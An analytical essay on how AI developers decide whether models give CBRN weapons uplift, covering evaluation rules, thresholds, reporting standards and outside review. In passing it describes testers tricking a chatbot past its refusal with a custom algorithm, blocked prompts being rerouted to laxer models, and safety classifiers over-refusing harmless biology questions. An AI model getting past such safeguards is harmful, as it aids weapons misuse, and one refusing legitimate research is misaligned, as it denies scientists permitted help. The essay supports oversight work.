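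The Active Site trial is better evidence because its participants had no teacher. More than half of the internet group learned to keep cells alive within eight weeks, which supports SecureBio's position. Hong and colleagues say this rate was much higher than anticipated and challenges the idea that the task requires a mentor, although they had assumed a rate of 53% when planning the trial. Only 12% of the same group produced a virus, compared with the 42% the researchers had assumed. Basic competence in one technique was not enough for most people to complete the whole sequence.

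Much of the disagreement is about what an attacker would need to do. The state programmes that Ouagrham-Gormley studied had military aims, which can require large quantities and dependable results. Someone who wanted to start an outbreak might need much less. If SecureBio is right about the simplest route, governments' many failures are less reassuring than they look. But most of the argument depends on that claim, and SecureBio could hardly publish full evidence for it without describing the route. Readers without the expertise to judge it have to rely on specialists who disagree with each other.

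Whichever side is right about beginners, inexperience does not hold back people who already work in laboratories. No published wet-lab trial seems to have measured how much a model helps them. According to the METR post, such trials would probably be considerably harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit and success at new research is difficult to define. The post urges researchers to begin pilot studies now.

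## How developers turn test results into a verdict

No trial has settled how much current models help either novices or experts, but developers still have to decide what safeguards each new model needs. They can add safeguards only after tests show that a model gives too much uplift, or add them unless tests show that it doesn't. These two approaches lead to different decisions when the evidence is unclear, as CBRN evidence usually is.

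### The same results under two rules

Suppose a developer decides that a model gives too much uplift if it at least doubles a novice's chance of completing a harmless laboratory task, and then gets mixed results for its new model. The model beats experts on a set of written questions. Three of eight red-teamers think it would help a novice significantly. In a trial, people with the model are 1.6 times as likely to succeed as people with only the internet, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.8 to 3.2.

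Two developers can read the same data correctly and make different decisions. One that follows the proof rule adds no safeguards, because no result shows that the model doubles anyone's chances, but one that follows the rule-out rule adds them, because the true ratio could easily be above 2.

A bigger trial might end the disagreement. If the ratio stayed the same, four times as many participants would narrow the interval to about 1.1 to 2.3, and the rules would still conflict. Sixteen times as many would narrow it to about 1.3 to 1.9, and the model would be cleared under both rules.

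The rules therefore give developers different reasons to test well. A developer that follows the proof rule may never have to act if it runs only small trials, because they rarely prove anything. Under the rule-out rule, safeguards stay in place after a weak trial, so a developer that wants to remove them has to run a better one.

The right rule depends on how much the safeguards cost and how much harm they would prevent. Safeguards are worth adding when p × L is greater than C, where p is the probability that the model is dangerous, L is the harm they would prevent if it is, and C is their cost. The probability therefore has to be greater than C/L, so if the harm is 20 times the cost, anything above 5% is enough. Waiting until the probability reaches 95% makes sense only if the harm barely exceeds the cost, which is hard to believe of attacks that could kill thousands. But L is smaller if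 the safeguards are easy to get around, or if an attacker can use another company's model.

### Google's alert for Deep Think

Google's framework uses the rule-out rule and also has an alert threshold, a lower test result meant to warn the company before a model reaches the Critical Capability Level. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), a model card, calls this a "safety buffer" and explains that if a model stays below the threshold, Google assumes that no model it develops before the next regular round of testing will reach the critical level.

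The alert must be far enough below the critical level to allow for both how much models improve between rounds of testing and how much a test can underestimate them. If the critical level is 100 on some scale, models gain at most 15 points between rounds, and a test may underestimate a model by up to 5, the alert has to be at 80 or lower. CBRN uplift has no such scale, so Google's experts have to judge how far below the critical level to set the alert.

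On 1 August 2025, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the alert threshold for CBRN. It based this mainly on the experts who had estimated substantial uplift in some parts of an attack, and on the model's general capabilities. It could not rule out that the model had also reached the critical level, and said a final assessment would need further study.

Google released the model anyway, with extra safeguards. It limited how many requests users could make and trained the model and its surrounding systems to block dangerous answers. Automated monitoring flagged possible misuse for human reviewers, including CBRN specialists, and Google could disable the accounts of serious offenders. The company reasoned that anyone making real progress towards a weapon would need many conversations, giving Google many chances to notice. Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety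 Council reviewed an internal safety case before launch. Under the rule-out rule, a developer can therefore release a model without knowing whether it has crossed the threshold, as long as the safeguards would be good enough if it had.

### A new measure and a lower result

On 22 September 2025, Google published the third version of its framework, which redefined the critical level in terms of expected harm. In November, Google DeepMind reported that further analysis had confirmed that Deep Think was below the critical level after all, and that Gemini 3 Pro had not even reached the alert threshold. The company explained that the revised framework was "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm" because it assessed the additional harm a model might cause rather than mainly its capability in isolation.

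Google tested Deep Think against the old definition and Gemini 3 Pro against the new one, so the results can't show whether the newer model was less dangerous. To separate the effect of changing the model from the effect of changing the definition, Google would have to report how Deep Think would have done against the new alert threshold and how Gemini 3 Pro would have done against the old one. It published neither result in November. It also didn't specify which definition it had used when it finally cleared Deep Think.

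Google has decent arguments on its side. The old definition concerned help with scientific protocols, and an attacker could get a lot of that help and still lack materials. Google had already acknowledged in August that a real attack would be prone to failure and would require restricted tools and materials. By November, it had also seen early results from the Active Site trial, in which few novices completed the core tasks, with or without models. Those results were a reason to lower its estimate of real-world harm, whichever definition it used.

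Google had also rewritten its definition of the alert threshold for cybersecurity, but Gemini 3 Pro still reached it. The model solved 11 of the 12 hardest challenges in one set, compared with six for the Gemini 2.5 models. Google then tested it on 13 challenges that were more realistic. It solved none of them from start to finish, so Google concluded that it was below the critical level. Outsiders can follow that reasoning, but Google published no comparable score for CBRN, so they have to take the recalibration there largely on trust.

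The wording of Google's conclusion is also weaker than the rule-out rule requires. The company says its decision depends on whether it can rule out additional harm at severe scale, but it writes that the results "do not show evidence" that Gemini 3 Pro would give such uplift. A test can fail to show evidence of danger because it is too weak to detect any. Google's experts may well have had stronger grounds, but the result as worded would satisfy the proof rule.

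A smaller gap is that the version tested may not be the version released. Google ran its full set of CBRN tests on an earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro, then used general capability tests and limited extra CBRN testing to judge that the final version was not materially different. By contrast, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) credits Anthropic with running the final rounds of safety tests for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the version it released.

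Google kept its CBRN safeguards on Gemini 3 Pro as a precaution. The safeguards block answers that would help with an attack "in a concrete way" and allow answers that are abstract, generic or easy to find in a textbook. Users of the released model would therefore tend to get accurate but incomplete answers, even if the model could give fuller ones.

### Later Gemini models

Google's verdict has since moved back towards concern.

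| Date | Model | Google's verdict on CBRN | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Alert threshold reached; critical level not ruled out until later | Added, with an internal safety case |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Alert threshold not reached | Kept as a precaution |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Alert threshold not reached | Kept |
| October 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | In biology, Google can't rule out that the model is approaching the critical level | Strengthened |

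Google's February verdict closely resembles the one for Gemini 3 Pro, with several words changed. Google had described Gemini 3 Pro's information as "accurate and occasionally actionable", and it described the February model's as "highly accurate and actionable". Gemini 3 Pro had "generally" failed to give complete or novel instructions, while the February model "still" failed to do so "for critical stages". By this description, the gap had narrowed from most of the task to its most important parts, but the official result was the same.

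Eight months later Google could no longer give that result. According to thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, the company reported "a significant step up in capability" and could not rule out that Argon, without its safeguards, was approaching CBRN Uplift Level 1 for biological information. "Approaching" is an odd word here, because a model that might be near a threshold differs from one that might have crossed it, as Deep Think might have. The phrase sounds more like an alert than a failure to rule out the critical level. Restricting the verdict to biology is an improvement, though, because the earlier verdicts combined four kinds of weapon for which Google had different evidence.

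### Anthropic's decisions on Opus 4 and Sonnet 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which had stronger protection against misuse and theft than ASL-2. It applied the ASL-3 safeguards because it could not rule out that Opus 4 gave the kind of uplift that called for them. It released Claude Sonnet 4 at the same time under ASL-2.

The weapons-acquisition trial shows how one rule could produce both decisions. Anthropic's limit for acceptable risk was a score 2.8 times that of the internet-only group. People with either model scored below that limit, but the groups were small. The table gives rough 95% intervals for the ratios, under the same assumptions as before.

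| Model | Ratio | Rough 95% interval | Proof rule | Rule-out rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.70 | 1.2 to 2.5 | No extra safeguards | No extra safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.53 | 1.8 to 3.6 | No extra safeguards | Extra safeguards |

Anthropic did not present its reasoning this way, it used other tests too, and its figure for Sonnet 4 may be too low. Still, the rule-out rule matches what the company did, whereas under the proof rule neither model would have received ASL-3 safeguards.

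Anthropic still takes this approach at CB-1, the threshold for help with known weapons. It treated Claude Opus 5 as having crossed CB-1 partly because it had already treated weaker models that way. This is sensible, but a precaution taken for one model can then carry over to all its successors with little new evidence. Anthropic would drop the precaution only if a stronger model did worse on the tests or better trials showed that the original concern was mistaken.

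### Mythos 5 and the higher threshold

Anthropic seems to have been less cautious in applying CB-2, its threshold for novel weapons. In June 2026 it judged that Claude Mythos 5 did not reach the threshold, though it called this judgment "much less clear" than earlier ones and warned of significant uplift to well-resourced threat actors.

The verdict and the warning are compatible, because a model can help a wealthy team considerably without replacing the specialists that CB-2 is about. But under a strict rule-out rule, Anthropic would have to rule out that Mythos 5 had crossed CB-2, and "much less clear" doesn't sound like a confident exclusion. The company may have been confident enough by its own standard. If so, it was less cautious about CB-2 than about CB-1, even though a mistake about CB-2 could do far more harm.

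The result matters because the cases Anthropic disclosed in September suggest that the safeguards for CB-1 don't protect very well against well-resourced teams, since the company had designed its classifier with novices in mind. If the safeguards on Mythos 5 had the same design, they were aimed at novices rather than the people Anthropic was warning about.

### OpenAI's precaution becomes permanent

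In July 2025, ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks for its user, became the first model that OpenAI treated as High in biology and chemistry. In a nearly pure example of the rule-out rule, the company applied the safeguards as a precaution while saying it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

OpenAI has applied the High label to its leading models ever since, including GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026. GPT-6 Astra's scores on laboratory knowledge strengthened the evidence for the label, but OpenAI still applies it as a precaution and still judges that its models fall short of Critical.

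Giving every leading model the same label for 16 months is a safe choice, but the label becomes less informative over time. ChatGPT agent and GPT-6.2 Astra are both rated High, so the label doesn't show how much more Astra can do. The decision that could still change is whether to rate a model Critical, and that decision has the least evidence behind it.

### What each mistake costs

If a developer clears a dangerous model, the model may help someone carry out an attack, but restricting a harmless one deprives legitimate scientists of some help every day, without much publicity.

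Google DeepMind reported that Deep Think sometimes refused harmless requests, and that it scored 9.9% worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro on a test of following instructions while remaining safe. The test covered all subjects, so biology may account for little of the drop. OpenAI's biology model, GPT-Rosalind-6, allows a more direct estimate of how much safety limits restrict answers in biology. It has looser limits than GPT-6 Astra and correctly answered 15 percentage points more of the questions on one test of risk-related biology. A vaccine researcher would presumably want some of those additional answers.

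Whether safeguards are worth the research time they take up depends on how much they reduce the chance of an attack, which nobody can measure. Suppose, as an invented example, that refusals take up an hour a month for each of 200,000 scientists. That is 2.4 million hours a year, or about 1,300 years of full-time work. If the safeguards reduce the yearly chance of an attack that would kill 100,000 people by one in 10,000, they save ten lives a year on average. It isn't obvious that this is worth 1,300 years of research, some of which might save lives too. If they reduce the chance by one in 100, they save an average of 1,000 lives a year, and hardly anyone would object to the lost time.

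Two other considerations favour caution. First, a developer can relax a filter that proves too strict, but it can't undo an epidemic or recall the weights of an open model. Second, excessive and insufficient caution harm different people. Customers who meet too many refusals may leave, which immediately loses the developer money, whereas the victims of an attack would mostly be strangers to the company. A developer weighing only its own interests would therefore lean towards too few safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI have nevertheless chosen precaution at their lower thresholds, so commercial pressure isn't the only influence on these decisions.

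Developers can also ease the trade-off by giving verified scientists a version with fewer restrictions, as with GPT-Rosalind-6. Strict safeguards for everyone else then obstruct fewer legitimate users, so they are worth adding at a lower probability of danger. However, independent researchers and small laboratories may struggle to get approved, and an attacker with a respectable employer may get approved easily.

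Refusals can also just send people to more permissive models, as when the operator of a platform in Anthropic's September cases rerouted blocked prompts. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, allows for this. Google judges whether a model has reached the critical level by comparing it with a world without generative AI. But when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it may also consider whether other public models have similar capabilities and weaker safeguards. A model could therefore reach the critical level and still be released with lighter safeguards than it would need if no similar model were public.

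### Why a single high threshold can favour "not crossed"

Critics can argue more generally, without accusing any company of bad faith, that a single threshold set at a very high level of harm favors the verdict "not crossed". Tests measure that harm only indirectly, so each result can be explained without concluding that the model crossed the threshold. For example, high scores on questions show knowledge that is necessary but not sufficient to cause the harm, red-teamers may find that the model helps mostly by saving time, and a trial may have too few successes to prove anything. If the only options are "crossed" and "not crossed", and "crossed" requires convincing evidence, most uncertain cases will end as "not crossed", and the published verdict can stay the same for years while models improve.

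How a developer combines its test results greatly affects the verdict. Suppose it runs four independent tests, each of which flags 70% of dangerous models and 20% of harmless ones.

| The developer acts if | Dangerous models it catches | Harmless models it restricts |
|---|---|---|
| All four tests raise an alarm | 24% | 0.2% |
| At least two do | 92% | 18% |
| Any one does | 99% | 59% |

A panel that requires all the tests to agree that a model is dangerous would miss three quarters of the dangerous models, even though each test alone would catch most of them. Real tests aren't independent, because several often rely on the same experts and assumptions, so the differences between the rows would be smaller. But a developer that calls its decision "holistic" doesn't have to say which row its rule is closest to, or whether it used the same rule last time.

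thezvi makes a similar point about all three companies. He thinks that holistic assessments work if a company has a strong safety culture and respects the spirit of its rules, and fail completely if it doesn't. The decisions so far have seemed reasonable to him, but he complains that "no one is willing to commit to anything".

One reply is that the bias comes from the burden of proof, not the height of the threshold. Under the rule-out rule, uncertainty pushes the verdict toward caution, as it did for Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent. That is true, but the rule is only as strict as the developer's standard for ruling something out, and the verdicts on Gemini 3 Pro and Mythos 5 show how much discretion that gives developers.

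Google would presumably reply that it builds in a margin. The alert threshold is meant to catch models before they reach the critical level, and Google also allows for uncertainty when it decides whether they have. However, version 3.1 lets the company change the threshold if models are improving too fast for the buffer to be adequate. The company may also change it after a model has triggered the alert, if it judges that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable. This can be legitimate, since an alert that harmless models keep triggering is useless. But the same experts decide whether the alert was false and where to set the new threshold.

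Developers also have some reason to keep the top threshold high. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) wrote in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that Google had sharpened its definitions to identify the threats that need the most rigorous governance, and that it would continue to apply safeguards before models reached those levels. Applying the strictest measures to every model with some knowledge of virology would burden a great many scientists and might leave a developer with less attention for models that pose more serious risks. However, safeguards below the threshold are largely up to the developer. Google kept safeguards on Gemini 3 Pro, but under its framework a model that has reached no threshold is acceptable to release.

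### Levels in between

Intermediate levels are the most practical answer to this problem. With a single threshold, a small measurement error can determine whether the framework requires full safeguards or none. With several levels, the same error moves a model by only one level, and the developer can strengthen its safeguards gradually. Lower levels may also be easier to test. If a smaller attack needs fewer steps, more people will succeed at a harmless version of the task, and a trial of realistic size can detect a difference.

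In April 2026, Google added such a level, the Tracked Capability Level for smaller attacks. Google's early warning tests also assess how close a model is to this level, but Google defines alert thresholds only for the critical levels. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses CBRN risk against the tracked and critical levels separately.

Mythos 5 is probably the best argument for adding a level between CB-1 and CB-2. A model that makes a well-funded team of ordinary biologists much more effective can fall between the two. Anthropic's earlier wording for CB-2, about uplift to moderately resourced teams with expert support, would have covered much of that gap. If the company restored that wording as a separate level, it could require safeguards against misuse by such teams without claiming that the model had crossed CB-2.

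More levels also mean more borderline cases, and each new boundary needs its own tests. A developer could avoid using the top level by putting every worrying model in a middle one and leaving it there. OpenAI's High category already holds models released more than a year apart. To prevent this kind of avoidance, a developer would have to say in advance what result would move a model to the top level, and keep to it.

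## Whether outsiders can check the verdict

A developer's promise about what result would change its verdict means little unless outsiders can check whether the developer kept it. Readers of a public report usually can't, because they see the verdict, some of the scores and an outline of the methods, but seldom the attack scenarios, the questions, the grading rules or how far the experts disagreed. Public reports also usually leave out the score that would have changed the verdict.

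For Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind reported that experts had red-teamed scenarios in all four CBRN domains and found minimal uplift. It didn't describe the scenarios, say how many experts took part or state where the CBRN alert threshold lay. Outsiders also can't tell from the published sentence whether all the experts agreed or only a narrow majority did.

According to Epoch AI, benchmarks were the only tests of biological risk whose results outsiders could clearly interpret. In the model cards it examined, they made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests of this risk, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. But verdicts depend increasingly on red-teaming and trials, which are much harder for outsiders to interpret.

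### Omissions that change how a score looks

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) examined three model reports from spring 2025 and found that quite small omissions could mislead a reader.

Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts and found that Gemini had beaten the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The experts had taken a harder version of the virology test, so the comparison is slightly unfair to them.

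OpenAI's report on o3 gave both that model and its predecessor, o1, a score of 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test. OpenAI had asked the models to pick one correct answer. When SecureBio later asked them to pick all the correct ones, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier format had hidden a real improvement, so a reader of the report would have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at virology. OpenAI was not concealing the improvement, since it stated which format it had used and SecureBio published its recommended format only afterwards.

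Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 described a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons but included no sample question, so readers couldn't tell whether the test required planning or only recalling facts.

None of the three reports included an example question, a full account of how the testers tried to get the model's best performance, or a description of what results would have overturned the conclusion. Three reports are a small sample, and Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed.

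### What STREAM asks for

Reed and two colleagues judged the reports against STREAM, a standard they had all helped write for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out its 28 criteria in *STREAM (ChemBio)* after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. A report earns a full point, half a point or nothing on each criterion.

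| Group of criteria | What a report should tell its readers |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance | Which attacker and ability the test concerns, what score would rule the danger in or out, and one example question |
| Construction and grading | How many questions there were, who or what graded the answers, and how often graders agreed |
| Elicitation | Which version of the model the testers used, which safeguards were active, and how the testers sought its best performance |
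| Performance | Typical or best scores, their uncertainty, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline | How people did on the same test, or why a human comparison wasn't suitable |
| Interpretation | The overall conclusion, what would have falsified it, how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and any notable disagreements |

In one of the standard's hypothetical examples, a developer tells an outside body before testing that a score below 60% would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level troubleshooting skill. A higher score would be only minor evidence that it has the skill, and would lead to more tests. A reader could then see whether the developer had changed the threshold after getting the result.

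STREAM measures how well a developer describes a test, so a badly designed test could get full marks if the report described it completely. The standard also doesn't cover red-teaming and gives only preliminary guidance on trials with people, so a developer could comply fully and still reveal little about the evidence that determined its verdict.

The information also has to be in the report itself. This requirement explains why Reed and colleagues found no example questions for benchmarks, although Epoch AI says outsiders can usually find them. Researchers often publish examples in the paper that introduces a benchmark, but developers then leave them out of their own reports.

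### How much developers could safely publish

Developers have good reason to withhold details that could help an attacker. A question with its answer might supply a missing step, and a realistic scenario might suggest a route the attacker had not considered. Withholding questions also helps keep the tests valid, because later models may learn published answers in training, and their scores would then measure memory.

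These reasons apply to some omissions more than others. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* divides information into three groups. Developers can publish their main findings and the limitations of their studies, share fully specified threat models with trusted networks, and disclose specific vulnerabilities only in private. In March 2025, the Forum advised that even the public group should include one example question from each benchmark, with hazardous details such as the name of a virus removed. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are all members, yet none of their three reports that spring included such a question.

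The table applies the same approach to the information that readers most often lack. The judgements about danger are rough ones.

| Information | How it could help an attacker | What a developer could probably publish |
|---|---|---|
| Attack scenarios | Shows which routes experts consider workable | The type of attacker, their resources and the number of stages |
| Questions and answers | May supply a missing step | One example with the hazardous parts removed |
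| Grading rules | May list what a workable plan needs | The general criteria and how often graders agreed |
| Experts' disagreements | Very little, if the reasons stay general | The range of ratings and the number of experts |
| The score that would change the verdict | Very little | The score, with the date on which the developer set it |

Readers could best judge how close a verdict was from the range of experts' ratings and the deciding score, and neither seems likely to help anyone make a weapon. A developer that weighs all its evidence together would have no single deciding score to publish. Reed and colleagues accept that this approach can be justified, but suggest that such a developer publish, before testing, a set of results that would indicate substantially more risk than expected. The developer could revise this set as the science improves.

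McCaslin and colleagues propose that when details must stay secret, the developer show them to an independent body, such as a government institute, and print that body's statement in the report. Readers then have to trust that body instead of the developer, so they need to know who it is.

### MCNAIR's review of Claude Mythos 5.1

In September 2026 an outside group called MCNAIR reviewed Anthropic's verdict that Claude Mythos 5.1 did not cross CB-2, the threshold for help with novel weapons. Working only from public evidence, MCNAIR agreed that the model probably did not cross the threshold, but it had three main criticisms of how Anthropic reached the verdict.

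The first criticism was that the verdict relied heavily on the opinions of very few experts. Some exercises may have involved fewer than ten, and only three gave feedback on the model's help with chemical weapons. Anthropic's system card supports this criticism. For instance, the crop-disease exercise described earlier involved only five biologists.

A small panel can easily miss a danger that only a minority of experts would recognise. If one in five qualified chemists would notice that a model's help was serious, a panel of three has a 51% chance (0.8³) of including none of them. That chance falls to 11% with ten chemists and about 1% with 20. Anthropic might struggle to recruit 20 people with the right knowledge, but it could at least say how much confidence it places in a panel of three.

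MCNAIR also suspected that Anthropic had not got the model's best performance in an automated test of designing RNA sequences. The system card says human participants should spend no more than two to three hours on the task. The model's two hours of tool use looks like a fair match for that time. It also had a graphics processor and an allowance of one million tokens, the small pieces of text that models process.

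A million tokens cost much less than two to three hours of a suitable scientist's time. MCNAIR priced the tokens at $50, using the rate for a related model, and the scientist's time at $150 to $250 an hour. Two to three hours would therefore cost $300 to $750, or 6 to 15 times as much as the tokens, though MCNAIR estimated the gap in resources at 2 to 10 times. A token budget that matched the scientist's cost might still be too small, because the well-funded teams that CB-2 describes could spend far more than $50 on a problem that mattered to them.

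A larger token allowance might not have changed the score, since the model could have run out of time or approaches to try before it ran out of tokens. Anthropic could show whether it would have by publishing how the score changes as the allowance grows, one of the remedies MCNAIR suggested.

The remaining criticism was about outside assessment. Anthropic had given third parties a version close to the final model to assess other risks, such as the model acting autonomously, but it disclosed no such assessment for chemical and biological weapons. MCNAIR's summary goes further and says Anthropic did not ask for one. The public evidence supports only the claim that none was disclosed, because a government could have tested the model without publishing anything, though a secret assessment wouldn't help readers judge the verdict.

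Anthropic does not appear to have replied publicly. MCNAIR's agreement with the verdict is only limited support, because someone who reads only the system card can check whether the conclusion follows from the published evidence, but not whether Anthropic left out contrary evidence.

### Reviewers who see unpublished evidence

SecureBio reviewed a recent Anthropic Risk Report with access to non-public information. MCNAIR recommends this arrangement as the minimum for major releases. The reviewer would see all the unpublished data behind the verdict, ask follow-up questions and publish its own conclusions. Such a reviewer can find missing evidence without repeating expensive trials.

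SecureBio has published the rules it follows when it tests models itself. It asks for a version of the model as close as possible to the one the developer will release, and another without safety filters or safety training. It keeps some test questions private so it can check whether a model does suspiciously well on the ones others have seen. It accepts funding from developers for some of this work, but never on condition of a particular result. Developers may read a report before publication and identify confidential business information for removal, but they may not remove unfavourable findings. If SecureBio removes anything, it says whether this materially affects its conclusions.

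That rule addresses a problem with redacted documents. For example, the public contents list of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report includes an appendix identified only by a note that it has been redacted, so an ordinary reader can't tell whether the missing pages matter.

A reviewer with this kind of access can also disagree in public. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concerns a different danger, that AI systems which automate research could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic had argued that this risk from its models was very low at the time. METR saw non-public material, some of it from an earlier review, and concluded that the report did not adequately support that claim. This doesn't mean that the risk was high. METR (2026) later published an updated review alongside the original and listed the differences.

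Google told readers much less about its unnamed testers' work on Gemini 3 Pro. The testers chose their own methods, which is an important safeguard, but Google's report only briefly summarises their findings, and Google itself judged whether those findings were consistent with its own. Readers would not know if the testers thought Google had summarised their findings badly.

Other developers have named organisations, though there may be security reasons for keeping individual experts anonymous. The Future of Life Institute's comparison from late 2025 lists SecureBio, Deloitte, Signature Science and Faculty among the partners in Anthropic's biological tests, and SecureBio as an outside evaluator for OpenAI.

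### Government testers

Governments can employ people with security clearances and don't need a developer's money. The largest public tester is the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Its chemical and biological team assesses what models can do and how well safeguards work, to inform governments and developers, according to an AISI recruitment notice. The team includes virologists, bacteriologists and software engineers.

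The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four of the institute's experts trying to trick a chatbot into explaining how to make a biological weapon. When it refused, they used a custom algorithm. This tests the chatbot's safeguards rather than uplift.

In April 2026 AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Claude Mythos Preview for safety testing, according to News Times. The institute released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. That was fast, but the main concern about the model was its ability to exploit flaws in computer networks. Laboratory tests of how much a model helps people with biology take months.

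AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), was due to receive about $10 million in 2026. The British government had committed £360 million (roughly $480 million) to AISI. That sum covers more than one year, but even spread over a decade it would be nearly five times CAISI's 2026 budget a year. In October the UK added another £120 million.

With so little money, CAISI has to choose its tests carefully. The Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* recommends that it start with the outcomes that matter most, identify which AI capabilities would contribute to them, and build tests for those capabilities, because a less selective approach could be costly and give too much attention to less serious risks. The drawback is that smaller attacks would again get less attention.

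Both institutes depend on developers for access to unreleased models. They also have to decide how much to publish, and a government may have its own reasons to withhold findings, especially about nuclear weapons.

### The UK AI Biosecurity Lab

In October 2026 the UK announced another institution, the AI Biosecurity Lab, but its published plans don't include checking developers' verdicts. According to the government's description, reproduced in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab*, the Lab will initially use AI to detect biological threats earlier and to speed up the development of vaccines, treatments and other countermeasures. It will be an independent non-profit with a scientific advisory committee.

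According to the Hindustan Times, the Lab also aims to ensure that AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon. The government mentions preventing biological threats, including those that AI makes possible, but not testing companies' models. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* noted that further details of the Lab's remit had yet to emerge, so this could change.

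If the Lab started to assess models, its funding would be awkward because OpenAI and Anthropic, whose products it would be judging, would be supplying up to two thirds of its initial resources. The two companies have committed up to £200 million between them, mostly in computing and credits for using their models, and the government is providing £100 million. AISI, which already does this kind of testing, is funded separately.

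### What the law requires

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes closest to requiring outside assessment. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers all four CBRN domains and commits signatories to using independent external evaluators for their most capable models. Exceptions include models that are similarly safe to one already assessed and companies that looked for qualified evaluators but found none. The detailed report goes to the EU's AI Office, and the public may get only a summary.

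California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, mainly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, and must say to what extent third parties were involved. A developer that involved no third parties could comply by saying so. Developers may redact information to protect trade secrets or public safety, but they must explain the redactions as far as they can and keep the unredacted version. New York's RAISE Act also focuses on disclosure.

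In June 2026 Anthropic proposed requiring developers to use external evaluators and disclose the results. The proposal prioritizes biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research, but not chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. The requirement might therefore do little for the domains with the least public evidence.

### The developer's conflict of interest

The case for outside checks holds even if everyone at the developer is honest. A developer writes the threshold, designs most of the tests, chooses the experts and interprets the results, and it earns money when the model is released. This conflict of interest may not matter when the evidence is clear. In a borderline case, however, employees working to a launch date could make each small judgement in favour of release, and nobody outside would see the combined effect.

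McCaslin and colleagues point to companies in other industries that misled the public about safety, including tobacco firms, the drug maker Merck and Volkswagen. They chose these cases as examples of failure, so the cases don't show how common such behaviour is. Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that reduced emissions during official tests, and the problem came to light after independent researchers measured emissions on the road. For AI, the equivalent is to test the version that customers will use, as well as one without safeguards.

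The risk of being ruined by a catastrophe gives developers a reason to be careful, but a weaker one than society has, because a company can lose no more than it is worth and an epidemic could do far more damage than that. It may also be impossible to establish which model an attacker used, or whether it made a difference.

A better reply is that developers have often decided against their immediate interests. OpenAI applied its High safeguards and Anthropic its ASL-3 safeguards without proof that they were necessary, which is evidence of good faith. But neither company has said that a model crossed its higher threshold for these weapons, which would have greater consequences for a release. Anthropic also reworded its higher threshold and probably made it harder to reach.

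Developers might also object that outsiders have their own interests. A biosecurity organisation may attract more funding when AI looks dangerous, and an evaluator that depends on developers for access may hesitate to offend them. The field is small, and experts move between organisations. Chen Bo Calvin Zhang, who led the trial of novices described earlier, has worked at OpenAI since June, according to the Hindustan Times. *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) reported that Matt Clifford, who praised the new Biosecurity Lab on Anthropic's behalf, used to advise the British prime minister on AI. Neither move suggests wrongdoing, but excluding everyone with such ties would leave few qualified people.

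Limiting what an interested party can do is more practical. For example, the Frontier Model Forum, whose members sell the models, helped to fund and coordinate the Active Site laboratory trial. But the trial used random assignment, blinded judging and a main measure registered in advance, so a funder would have found it hard to influence the result.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, can now demand an outside audit of the company's Risk Reports. It had not done so when Anthropic published its August 2026 report, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

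Without such audits, most outside pressure on safeguards comes from customers, who notice only when a safeguard blocks a legitimate question. Biologists complained when the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 blocked ordinary questions, and the Hindustan Times reports that an update in August cut those false blocks by about 85%. Customers could see that improvement, but not whether the looser classifiers also let dangerous requests through more often. An evaluator would have to test that with questions no legitimate customer would ask.
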